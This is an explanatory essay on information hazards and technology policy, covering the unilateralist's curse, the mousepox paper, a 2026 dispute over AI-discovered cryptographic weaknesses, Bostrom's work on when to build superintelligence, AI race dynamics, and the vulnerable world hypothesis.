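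The figures depend heavily on the actors' errors being independent. If all twenty made the same mistake, they would behave like one actor and the risk would stay at 16 per cent. Real scientists share much of their training, so the real risk presumably lies between these two cases. But the model leaves out people who would publish for money, fame or malice, and they make disclosure more likely.

One of the historical examples Bostrom and colleagues gave was the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it uses, so a chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell nobody, though he assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he feared that the Germans might be working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's own bomb project.

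The governments that knew how the hydrogen bomb worked had all kept it secret, but in the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it. They believed that secrecy allowed a small elite to control nuclear policy, and they accepted that publication might help other countries to build the bomb. The paper leaves open whether Rotblat or the magazine did more harm than good. It is more definite that Thomas Austin did harm when he imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia for hunting in 1859.

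The curse also works in reverse, when any one actor can block something good that needs everyone's cooperation. A single permanent member can veto a resolution of the United Nations Security Council, and some treaties come into force only if every signatory ratifies them. A worldwide ban on a technology is vulnerable to both forms of the curse, because one state that underestimates the danger can keep the ban from taking effect, and one developer who makes the same mistake can break it afterwards.

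### The principle of conformity and its critics

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity" for groups whose members act for the common good and can each carry out or spoil a project alone. Under this principle, each member should become less willing to do either, by enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting alone. They described three ways to follow it.

The most natural response is for the actors to share evidence and talk, but they may not know who the others are. When the dispute is about whether to disclose something, sharing the evidence may also cause the harm they are trying to avoid.

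Actors can also discount their own estimates, as experienced bidders do at auctions. Suppose that true values follow a normal distribution around zero and that everyone's errors are as large as in the example above. A single actor should go ahead whenever the estimate is positive, but each of two actors should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for an estimate above 1. If the true value is −1, the higher threshold reduces the chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead from 50 per cent to 9. If the true value is +1, at least one still acts 94 per cent of the time. The extra caution seldom prevents a worthwhile action in this example, but real actors rarely know how many others there are or how large their errors might be.

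Finally, actors can keep their own opinions but defer to the group when they act. They might obey existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how one would turn out. In the example with five actors and a true value of −1, a majority makes the wrong decision only 3 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent when each actor decides alone. National laws may just move the problem from individuals to countries, because the most optimistic country will permit what the others forbid.

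In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists deferred to one another in this way by agreeing to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. This limited relinquishment succeeded without a world government, but it lasted less than a year and nobody had to give up the technology for good.

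The main objection is that conformity would have silenced people we now admire. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of those with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so if he had deferred to an imaginary vote among them, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that, judging by history, it is not at all clear that universal conformity would have done more good than harm. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its case against them on this concession.

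They replied that successful rebels may simply be more memorable than harmful ones. They also suggested that past societies suppressed dissent so strongly that the curse usefully corrected for it, whereas science now rewards originality and needs the correction less. Both replies are plausible, but neither was supported by a count of cases. A stronger answer is that any list of past unilateral acts contains only mistakes that humanity survived, so it is weak evidence about how much independence to allow with technologies that could end civilization.

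It is also unclear who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues thought that Ellsberg might have been right to leak if the imaginary electorate included outsiders. But people who can choose the electorate can often determine the result. Restricting the vote to those able to act would exclude some people who lack the ability because they thought the work too dangerous to begin. Bostrom and colleagues left this question open, and until it is settled, people cannot get definite advice from the principle in many of the hardest cases.

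*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse does not afflict every agent, because actors who understand their situation can allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues agreed that this was true of ideally rational actors, but doubted that human beings could do the calculation. A more serious limitation is that the principle restrains only people who accept it and want to serve the common good. It has no effect on a spy, or on a researcher abroad who makes the same discovery without knowing that anyone is keeping it secret.

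### The mousepox paper

The mousepox experiment that Bostrom mentioned in 2002 is a good test of how much anyone can gain by withholding a result. Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Australia added a mouse gene to the mousepox virus. The altered virus suppressed part of the animals' immune response and killed even mice that were naturally resistant to the disease. They published the work in the *Journal of Virology* in 2001. Mousepox is harmless to people but related to smallpox, so the result suggested that someone could make a human virus deadlier in a similar way.

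Giving up weapons research would not have prevented this discovery, because the team was working on a contraceptive for mice. Leaving the methods out of the paper would have reduced the data hazard but not the idea hazard, since a competent virologist could learn a great deal from the finding alone. The virologists Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs wrote in the same journal later that year that the outcome could have been predicted. If so, keeping the result secret would have given little protection against experts. It might have given more protection against people who would never have thought of the experiment, but it would also have withheld a warning from vaccine developers.

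Bostrom and colleagues reported that a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice on them, in response to two studies of that period, presumably including this one. They thought this may have helped to lift the curse. Screening makes it harder for a single enthusiastic editor to overrule the rest, but an author can still post a rejected paper online. It also begins only after the experiment, when the whole research team already knows the result.

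### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

The same questions arose in 2026, when AI systems helped to find weaknesses in the codes that protect the internet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the leading AI companies and the US government had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google reported much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked for a pause. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

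In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography in use. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the official post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. Both planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule.

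Two laboratories had reached similar results independently within months, much as Rotblat had expected other physicists to do. The secret began to leak before the announcement. On 28 November, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook 2026) mentioned speculation that AI companies were withholding results too dangerous to publish, and gave a reason to doubt it. The official warnings created another idea hazard, because every codebreaker could learn from them that the weaknesses exist, that AI can help to find them, and that the post-quantum standards are the wrong place to look. But the government could hardly urge everyone to replace their codes without giving a reason.

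The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser objected to part of the response (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepted that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, to allow time to assess and fix the problem, but she opposed slowing discovery itself, arguing that cryptography is strong largely because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

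The best argument for a pause is that rivals cannot steal a discovery nobody has made. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work and use it to break encryption. This is an enemy hazard, and the reasoning resembles Bostrom's argument that a country with a military lead may do better to slow its research. Both arguments work only if rivals could not make the discovery themselves.

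杨 (2026), in *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制*, a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, gives some reason to think that rivals could catch up during a pause. It cites an estimate that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic had already paused its work for nearly two months, which would have used up about two thirds of that lead. This comparison is rough, because a general lead in AI may differ from a lead in codebreaking. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's approach would fail because foreign companies can do the same research without restriction.

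Sources in the Reuters report said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, but VandeHei found it unclear whether all three had, and the joint statement announced no pause. The NSA was also considering longer-lasting rules. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* lists security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and limits on commercial users' ability to search for weaknesses. The agency would also see important findings first, according to 杨, and some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own classified results.

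Kantrowitz's warning about insiders also applies here. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that on 2 December the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, but in a joint statement with two other federal bodies the same day, it reported no immediate and widespread threat. The two assessments may be compatible, but outsiders can't check, because only the companies and the officials they consult know what the weaknesses are.

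Goldwasser's distinction between disclosure and discovery seems right in this case, mainly because a replacement for the weak codes already exists. Withholding the methods for some months gives people time to install it, which is what differential technological development recommends. Stopping the research would also stop researchers from testing the replacement. On 30 November Anthropic published an AI-discovered quantum attack on some of the mathematics used in post-quantum encryption. Goldwasser notes that the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten current systems, but defenders are better off knowing about it before the whole internet depends on post-quantum encryption. Her argument is much weaker for something like an engineered virus with no vaccine, where finding more ways to attack may give defenders nothing they can use in time.

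## Whether every possible technology gets built, and the case of superintelligence

Secrecy and pauses can delay a technology, but forgoing it for good means that nobody ever develops it. Bostrom thought this unlikely as long as science as a whole continues. He also did not want humanity to forgo one very dangerous technology, superintelligence. He asked when to build it, and his answers depended on what would be lost by waiting and who would lose it.

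### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) expected that if technology keeps developing on a broad front, people will in the long run obtain most of the important basic capabilities that any possible technology could give them. His stronger technological completion conjecture is that they will obtain all of these capabilities unless scientific and technological efforts effectively stop.

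The conjecture concerns capabilities, such as curing a disease or destroying a city, rather than particular machines. Bostrom accepted that research funding can make some capabilities arrive sooner. But he thought the neglected ones would arrive too, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and deeper understanding eventually make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. He did not say when or in what order capabilities would arrive, and he did not claim that research will continue or that people will use every capability they obtain.

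Bostrom saw two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would reach it. Or it might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though they carry on with other research. That would be a permanent and successful case of limited relinquishment, so anyone who believes in such cases has to reject the conjecture. A stable singleton could bring one about by permanently banning a single field and allowing the rest, so the conjecture is more plausible for a divided world than for a united one.

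Human cloning, nuclear-propelled spacecraft and the cobalt bomb are possible counterexamples. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has shown that they cloned a person. From 1958 to 1965, American engineers worked on Project Orion, a spacecraft propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space made it illegal to fly, and the government stopped paying for it. In 1950 Leo Szilard described a hydrogen bomb encased in cobalt, whose fallout might kill everyone, and no country is known to have built one.

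People can leave a feasible technology alone for decades, but that can't refute a claim about the indefinite future, and it is hard to think of any evidence that could. Bostrom also left "important" and "basic" undefined, so a defender of the conjecture can call an unbuilt technology unimportant, or expect something else to provide the same capability, as better rockets might do for Orion. Cloning fits his reasoning best, since each improvement in animal cloning makes human cloning easier for whoever eventually wants to try it. The conjecture is too vague to treat as a law, but it gives good reason to expect limited relinquishment to become harder to maintain as the surrounding science advances.

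In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom accepted the conjecture for the sake of argument but attacked a conclusion that scientists often draw from it. When a government proposes to cut a field's funding because of its risks, scientists reply that the cut is futile because researchers elsewhere will do the work anyway. He noted that nobody makes this argument against an increase in funding. The double standard may come from self-interest, but it can also reflect a real trap. Suppose a technology gives a small benefit to the country that develops it but does greater harm to the whole world. If every country assumes that another will develop it anyway, each has a reason to take the benefit, and the world ends up worse off.

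Bostrom gave two replies to the futility argument. The first is that research might cease before it is complete, for example because of an existential disaster. The second is that even if a technology is certain to arrive, it matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what context. Differential technological development needs only the second reply, so unlike permanent limited relinquishment, it is compatible with the conjecture.

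### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

In 2002 Bostrom considered superintelligence especially worth promoting, even though he ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the sudden ways humanity could die out. A superintelligence could advise people on policy and speed up work on defences against hostile nanobots. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

The 2014 book develops this into an argument about order. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can deal with the dangers of nanotechnology, so humanity faces only the risk from superintelligence, whereas if nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces both risks. Suppose that nanotechnology carries a 20 per cent risk of existential disaster and superintelligence 30 per cent. The total risk is then 30 per cent if superintelligence comes first and 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 44 per cent, if nanotechnology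 does. On these figures, superintelligence should come first even though it is the more dangerous technology.

This argument works only if superintelligence will be built eventually. If people could permanently forgo it, they would face only the 20 per cent risk from nanotechnology, and doing so would be safest. Bostrom's case for having superintelligence early thus depends on something like the completion conjecture, at least for this technology.

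The argument also favours a particular order more than it favours speed. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had already explained why speed matters little to someone who counts all possible future people equally. He calculated that, even on conservative assumptions, every second of delay in colonizing the nearby galaxies loses about 100 trillion potential human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, a delay of 10 million years loses only 1 per cent of that future, the same as a 1 per cent chance of extinction. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He added that people who care only about those already alive have more reason to hurry, since existing people must live long enough to benefit.

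By 2014 Bostrom was more definite that superintelligence itself would be safer if it came later. Researchers had only recently recognized the control problem, which is how to make a superintelligence do what its makers want, and most of the best ideas about it were less than ten years old. More time would allow more progress. International cooperation and general good sense might also improve, though he left readers to decide how optimistic to be about that. He tentatively concluded that, for someone who counts future people equally, faster progress in computer hardware was undesirable.

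Bostrom was just as cautious about whole brain emulation, a substitute that looks safer. It would copy a human mind into a computer and might produce minds with human motives, so one could try to develop it before artificial intelligence. But artificial intelligence would still follow, and humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions. The research might also fail to produce emulations and instead yield "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without its motives and which Bostrom expected to be less safe than other designs. He called this kind of link a technology coupling. It makes it much harder to forgo one technology while encouraging a related one.

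### State risks and step risks

To work out how long to wait, Bostrom distinguished *state risk*, which builds up over time, from *step risk*, which comes with a single transition and ends with it. A soldier who keeps his head above the parapet runs a state risk, and so does a world exposed to asteroids or to nuclear war between rival states. A step risk need not depend on how fast the transition happens. Running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger, and Bostrom thought the creation of superintelligence might be similar.

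Suppose that building superintelligence today carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster, and that research reduces this risk by a twentieth each year. The table gives the total chance of disaster, from both waiting and the transition, for two levels of state risk. The numbers are invented.

| Delay | Step risk at launch | Total, if waiting adds 0.1% a year | Total, if waiting adds 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
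| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 years | 12% | 13% | 20% |
| 25 years | 6% | 8% | 26% |
| 50 years | 2% | 6% | 40% |
| 100 years | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |

The best delay is about 46 years with the low state risk and about four years with the high one. Even in the cautious case, waiting until the step risk has vanished is never best, because eventually another year of waiting adds more danger than another year of research removes. Binder (2021) weighed the same two risks in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent from AI could be a rational gamble for humanity.

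Bostrom believed that the present world is close to the low case. He thought an existential disaster within a decade would be very unlikely if technology stayed at its current level, so a ten-year delay would do little harm and might help a great deal. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on this chapter, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. It starts from the absence of visible aliens, which Bostrom had considered in 2002. If the improbable step that keeps civilizations from spreading across space lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a rogue superintelligence, because a rogue superintelligence could colonize space as visibly as its makers would have. Other dangers that arrive before superintelligence would then be greater than Bostrom assumed. But that step may just as well lie in the past, so the objection gives only a weak reason to hurry.

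Bostrom also described, without endorsing it, an argument for starting work on a technology because it is dangerous, and found an example in Drexler's writing about nanotechnology. The argument is that society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way, and that an earlier effort will take longer to succeed because the supporting technology is more primitive. Starting at once would therefore give the longest time to prepare. This reasoning depends on people being too foolish to respond to a plain warning, and Bostrom thought there might be moral reasons to avoid such manoeuvres, since they make it harder to trust what others say.

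### Developers who cut safety to win

The calculation above assumes that somebody can choose the date. In practice several developers may be racing, and each may fear that a delay would let another win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this in a 2013 technical report, later published as the journal article *Racing to the precipice* (2016). In the model, each team has a certain capability and decides how many safety precautions to take, which slow it down. The team with the best combination of high capability and few precautions builds the first AI, and the danger from that AI depends only on how many precautions the team took.

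The result is worst when all teams are equally capable. Suppose two such teams each value only their own safe victory. Both take enough care to have a 60 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, and each is equally likely to win, so each has a 30 per cent chance of winning safely. If one team cuts its safety level slightly, to 59 per cent, it wins for certain and raises its chance of winning safely to 59 per cent. The other team has the same incentive, so they undercut each other until neither spends anything on safety, although both would have done far better by staying at 60 per cent.

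The danger falls as differences in capability matter more, because a small cut in safety is then less likely to change who wins. It rises with the number of teams and with the enmity between them, since a team that would accept a rival's victory has less reason to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues also found, more surprisingly, that information increases the danger. A team that knows it is behind has to take more risks to catch up, and on balance this outweighs the extra caution possible for a team that knows it leads.

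In this very simple model, the teams cannot negotiate, and they know how much danger each cut in safety adds. Real developers might strike a deal, which would help, or underestimate the danger, which would make the race worse. The model still points to practical remedies, such as merging projects and giving competitors a share in each other's success. It also shows why one cautious developer achieves little by giving up alone. In a note to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom pointed out that a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

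### The bleeding world

Another note in the same paper questions whether waiting is cheap. Bostrom used the term "bleeding world hypothesis" for the idea that the world is losing potential value at a significant rate while it waits. If so, natural processes may be doing more damage than dangerous inventions would. Bostrom gave five examples of conditions under which the hypothesis could hold:

1. The person judging cares a lot about people who already exist. They are dying of ageing and other natural causes, and so losing both their present lives and the much better ones that advanced technology might give them.
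2. The person cares a lot about present suffering that more advanced technology could prevent.
3. There is a substantial risk to civilization that nothing we do affects, such as natural disasters or the random shutdown of a simulation we live in, and it accumulates with time.
4. Physics that we don't yet understand would allow us to start some fast-growing process that creates value, such as a cascade of new universes full of happy inhabitants, and the person cares about the scale of what is created.
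5. Other superintelligent beings, who can affect things the person cares about, want humanity to reach some advance soon, and value it much less if it comes late.

The last three are highly speculative, but the first two describe the world as it is. Whether the world is "bleeding" in these cases depends mainly on one's values. Someone who gives future generations equal weight can accept the same facts about the deaths and still think that waiting does little harm compared with extinction.

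### The 2026 paper on timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom adopts the first condition and works out what follows. He considers only the interests of people alive now, which he calls the person-affecting perspective, and sets aside simulations, aliens and other exotic matters. His opponents include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a global ban on advanced AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Bostrom answers that if *nobody* builds it, everyone dies too. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe.

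His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that the average person would live another 40 years without it. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent.

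The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. That is still an enormous gamble, but the calculation would no longer justify almost any level of danger.

Bostrom then lets people wait while research makes the launch safer. Let *m₀* be the annual death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m₁* the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which the risk of catastrophe falls. His formula for the best date amounts to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to (*m₀* − *m₁*) ÷ (*m₀* + *r*). It gives these results:

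| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom finds long delays worthwhile only when the initial risk is very high and safety research advances at a moderate rate. When research is very slow, waiting achieves little and people die in the meantime, and when it is very fast, a short delay is enough. Valuing distant years less than near ones generally lengthens the wait in this model, while a large improvement in the quality of life shortens it. Giving extra weight to the worst off also shortens it, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

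In a fuller version, Bostrom separates the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists from any pause between its completion and its release. He expects safety research to move fastest just after completion, when researchers can probe the actual system and use it to help them, and then to slow down after a year or so. A pause of some months or a few years is therefore often worthwhile, and reaching completion sooner may even be worthwhile too. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also recommends letting the release date depend on safety tests instead of fixing it in advance.

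He prefers some kinds of pause to others. A leading developer can use its lead to take extra precautions, and this pause ends automatically when a rival catches up, but he notes that current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but it could also push the work into the military or give officials the means to seize power. An international ban that covered every country's military might avoid some of these dangers, but he thinks it would be the most likely to become permanent relinquishment, since the work could not continue anywhere. Enforcing it might also lead towards a global totalitarian system. He is more open to a short agreement in which the United States and China suspend their largest training runs, perhaps with inspectors to check compliance.

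Bostrom lists many other ways in which a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early may discredit later ones. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may leap ahead dangerously when it ends. He does not estimate how likely these outcomes are, so the list is a reason to design a pause carefully but does not by itself count against having one.

### Whose interests count

Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 445*, headed a report on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with the conclusion that "we should go for it". Bostrom claims less, writing that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a preface to the forum version, he explained that he had also planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of existential risk, but had left this for future work that might never get done. A reply in the LessWrong discussion, evidently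 by Bostrom, adds that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that he endorses it all things considered.

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls such accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. By Bostrom's reckoning, someone his age should be more willing than a younger person to accept the risk, so Häggström is objecting to a policy that is supposed to benefit him.

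The strongest support for Häggström comes from Bostrom's own work. In 2003 he held that reducing existential risk by one percentage point could be worth a delay of 10 million years. In 2026 he found that building superintelligence could be better than never building it, even at a 97 per cent risk of extinction. Both results follow from their premises, and they differ almost entirely because the later one leaves out future generations. The surgery analogy hides this omission, because a patient who dies on the operating table leaves a family and a society behind. It also hides the lack of consent, because a patient chooses surgery for himself, whereas a superintelligence project, as Bostrom wrote in 2014, endangers everyone, including people who never agreed to it.

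Even on the person-affecting view, the case for speed depends on medicine having no other way to extend life. *Superintelligence 27* noted that people who care only about the living should become wary of existential risk again once they have a modest chance of living much longer by other means. Bostrom accepts this, and thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years. Someone who wants to save the people now alive therefore has good reason to fund research on ageing before accepting a large risk of killing them all.

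## The urn of inventions and the vulnerable world hypothesis (2019)

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, circulated in 2018 and published in 2019, Bostrom asked about dangerous inventions in general, including those whose dangers nobody suspects beforehand, whereas the builders of a superintelligence would at least know they were taking a risk. He compared invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. White balls are beneficial, while gray ones are moderately harmful or do both good and harm. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a popular version of the paper, Bostrom and van der Merwe add that a gray ball's net effect is difficult to estimate. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

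People have drawn many balls, mostly white and some gray, and Bostrom considered the overall effect so far overwhelmingly positive. The world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen in the last two centuries. But nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things. Bostrom wrote that if the urn contains a black ball and research continues, someone will eventually draw it, and he described humanity's present strategy as hoping that there isn't one.

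### Easy nukes

In his main thought experiment, Bostrom asks whether people could restrain themselves after drawing a black ball. He starts from a real event on 12 September 1933, when Leo Szilard read that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was so annoyed that he went for a walk, and on it he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass.

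Szilard first tries to keep the discovery secret, as he did in reality. Other physicists are bound to have the same idea, so he has to persuade them not to publish. Few will listen unless he explains why, but explaining spreads the secret. Meanwhile physics advances until any inventive science student can work out the method. Voluntary silence can therefore delay the technology but can't prevent it.

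Szilard wins over Albert Einstein, and they warn President Roosevelt. In Bostrom's story, the US government responds by banning nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, whereas the real one built the bomb as fast as it could. Officials can't justify the ban in public without giving the secret away, so they face enormous legal and political opposition. If they succeed anyway, university physics departments close, and the dismissed physicists wonder what the danger might be. Some of them work it out and reveal it to impress colleagues. Someone who opposes the ban publishes the secret, which the unilateralist's curse makes likely once enough people know it. Careless employees let it slip, and spies take it abroad, where scientists would have discovered it anyway. A ban on knowledge draws attention to what it forbids, and even a perfect ban in one country fails if foreigners can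 make the discovery.

The government could instead try to remove the ingredients. Metal is too basic to civilization to eliminate. Officials could close the glass factories and confiscate windowpanes and batteries, but pieces of glass would remain for a long time, and some people would hide their batteries. The public would probably accept such measures only after bombs had destroyed a few cities. Controls on materials work fairly well for uranium, but they fail when the ingredients are everywhere.

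Bostrom expected many cities to be destroyed by nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge, and people who just wanted to see what would happen. He compared them to the hackers who have shut down city services for ransom, though he granted that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon. In his optimistic ending, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, while the authorities keep order with informants, frequent raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb. But the survivors would remember the method or eventually rediscover it, and the danger would return once they could make sheet glass and electric generators again.

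"Easy nukes" shows that restraint after a discovery can fail completely, but not that it usually will, because Bostrom chose to give the weapon common ingredients and its victims no defence. Restraint works much better when the ingredients are rare. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have had one.

Bostrom concluded that humanity was lucky that nuclear bombs are hard to make. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives figures that make it seem less far-fetched that they could have been easy to make. Electricity equivalent to a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000, and the American B83 bomb costs even less, roughly $8,000 per kiloton. Energy is therefore not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. The weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that building a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple for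 someone who already had the plutonium. Much of the world's protection from home-made nuclear weapons thus depends on a single obstacle, the difficulty of obtaining the material.

### The hypothesis and its threshold

Bostrom introduced the vulnerable world hypothesis as the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. He then restated it more precisely. If technological development continues, civilization will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make its own devastation extremely likely, unless it "sufficiently exits" what he called the semi-anarchic default condition. This is today's world order, which he described by three features:

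1. **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make illegal acts virtually impossible for individuals and small groups, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes those acts.
2. **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
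3. **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the absence of an authority above states. Bostrom also used it for states' lack of full control over individuals. Even well-run countries have murders, which a society can survive as long as a murderer can't destroy a city.

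If the urn contains a black ball that nobody ever draws, the urn version of the hypothesis is true but the precise version may be false. Nielsen thinks people will never discover most possible technologies, because the number of ways to arrange matter and information is exponentially large. Bostrom needs something like his technological completion conjecture to conclude that someone will draw a black ball if the urn contains one.

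Bostrom defined "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is more than a billion people. That is more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. The Great Depression, by comparison, is thought to have cost the world at most 15 per cent of its output, and economies regained most of that loss before the decade was over.

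Bostrom also defined a stricter, existential version of the hypothesis, in which the default outcome at some level of technology is an existential catastrophe. A world could be vulnerable in the ordinary sense but not in this one if the survivors rebuilt. The pessimistic ending of "easy nukes" might meet both definitions, because a civilization that destroyed itself whenever it rediscovered glass and electricity would never reach technological maturity.

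Bostrom chose the lower threshold because he wanted to know whether the default condition is dangerous enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. He thought a catastrophe short of extinction would be enough. People who distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. People who value national sovereignty might reasonably prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

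This is plausible for someone who cares mainly about the people now alive, but it fits badly with maxipok, since a permanent global tyranny is an existential disaster and the death of 15 per cent of humanity is not, if civilization recovers. Someone following maxipok would therefore refuse to accept even a slightly higher risk of tyranny to prevent those deaths, unless the deaths also made some existential disaster more likely. The lower threshold makes the hypothesis easier to believe but weakens what follows from it. Bostrom acknowledged in a note that a threshold this low also makes it less clear that technology is more dangerous than nature.

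A world need not stay vulnerable. In "easy nukes", a vulnerability opens when someone discovers the method. It closes when people can reasonably afford to prevent unacceptable damage from the explosions, or when technology regresses so far that nobody can produce them. Regress may not be enough if finished bombs remain in storage. If no protective technology is possible and no regress occurs, the world is permanently vulnerable. Bostrom suspected that there may be no adequate protection against nuclear weapons. The hypothesis still doesn't imply that civilization is doomed, because a world can leave the default condition in a way that prevents a vulnerability from causing a catastrophe. Bostrom called such a world stabilized.

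Bostrom regarded the hypothesis as an open question. He did not claim that it is true, but he thought it unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false.

### Whether the safe record is evidence

The most obvious evidence against the hypothesis is that people have drawn many balls and none was black. Bostrom attributed this to luck, not to care or wisdom. In *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect*, a comment in the journal that published Bostrom's paper, Ćirković (2025) replied that luck is notoriously hard to prove in science. Calling humanity lucky assumes that it might have drawn a black ball, which is part of what the hypothesis has to establish. Bostrom's denial that wisdom was responsible is better supported, since nobody knew in 1933 how hard a nuclear bomb would be to build.

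A simple model shows how much the record can prove. Suppose that every draw has the same unknown chance of being black, and that before the first draw all values of this chance were equally likely. After *n* safe draws, the chance that the next *m* include at least one black ball is *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1). With 1,000 safe draws so far, a made-up number, this gives:

| Further draws | Chance of at least one black ball |
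|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

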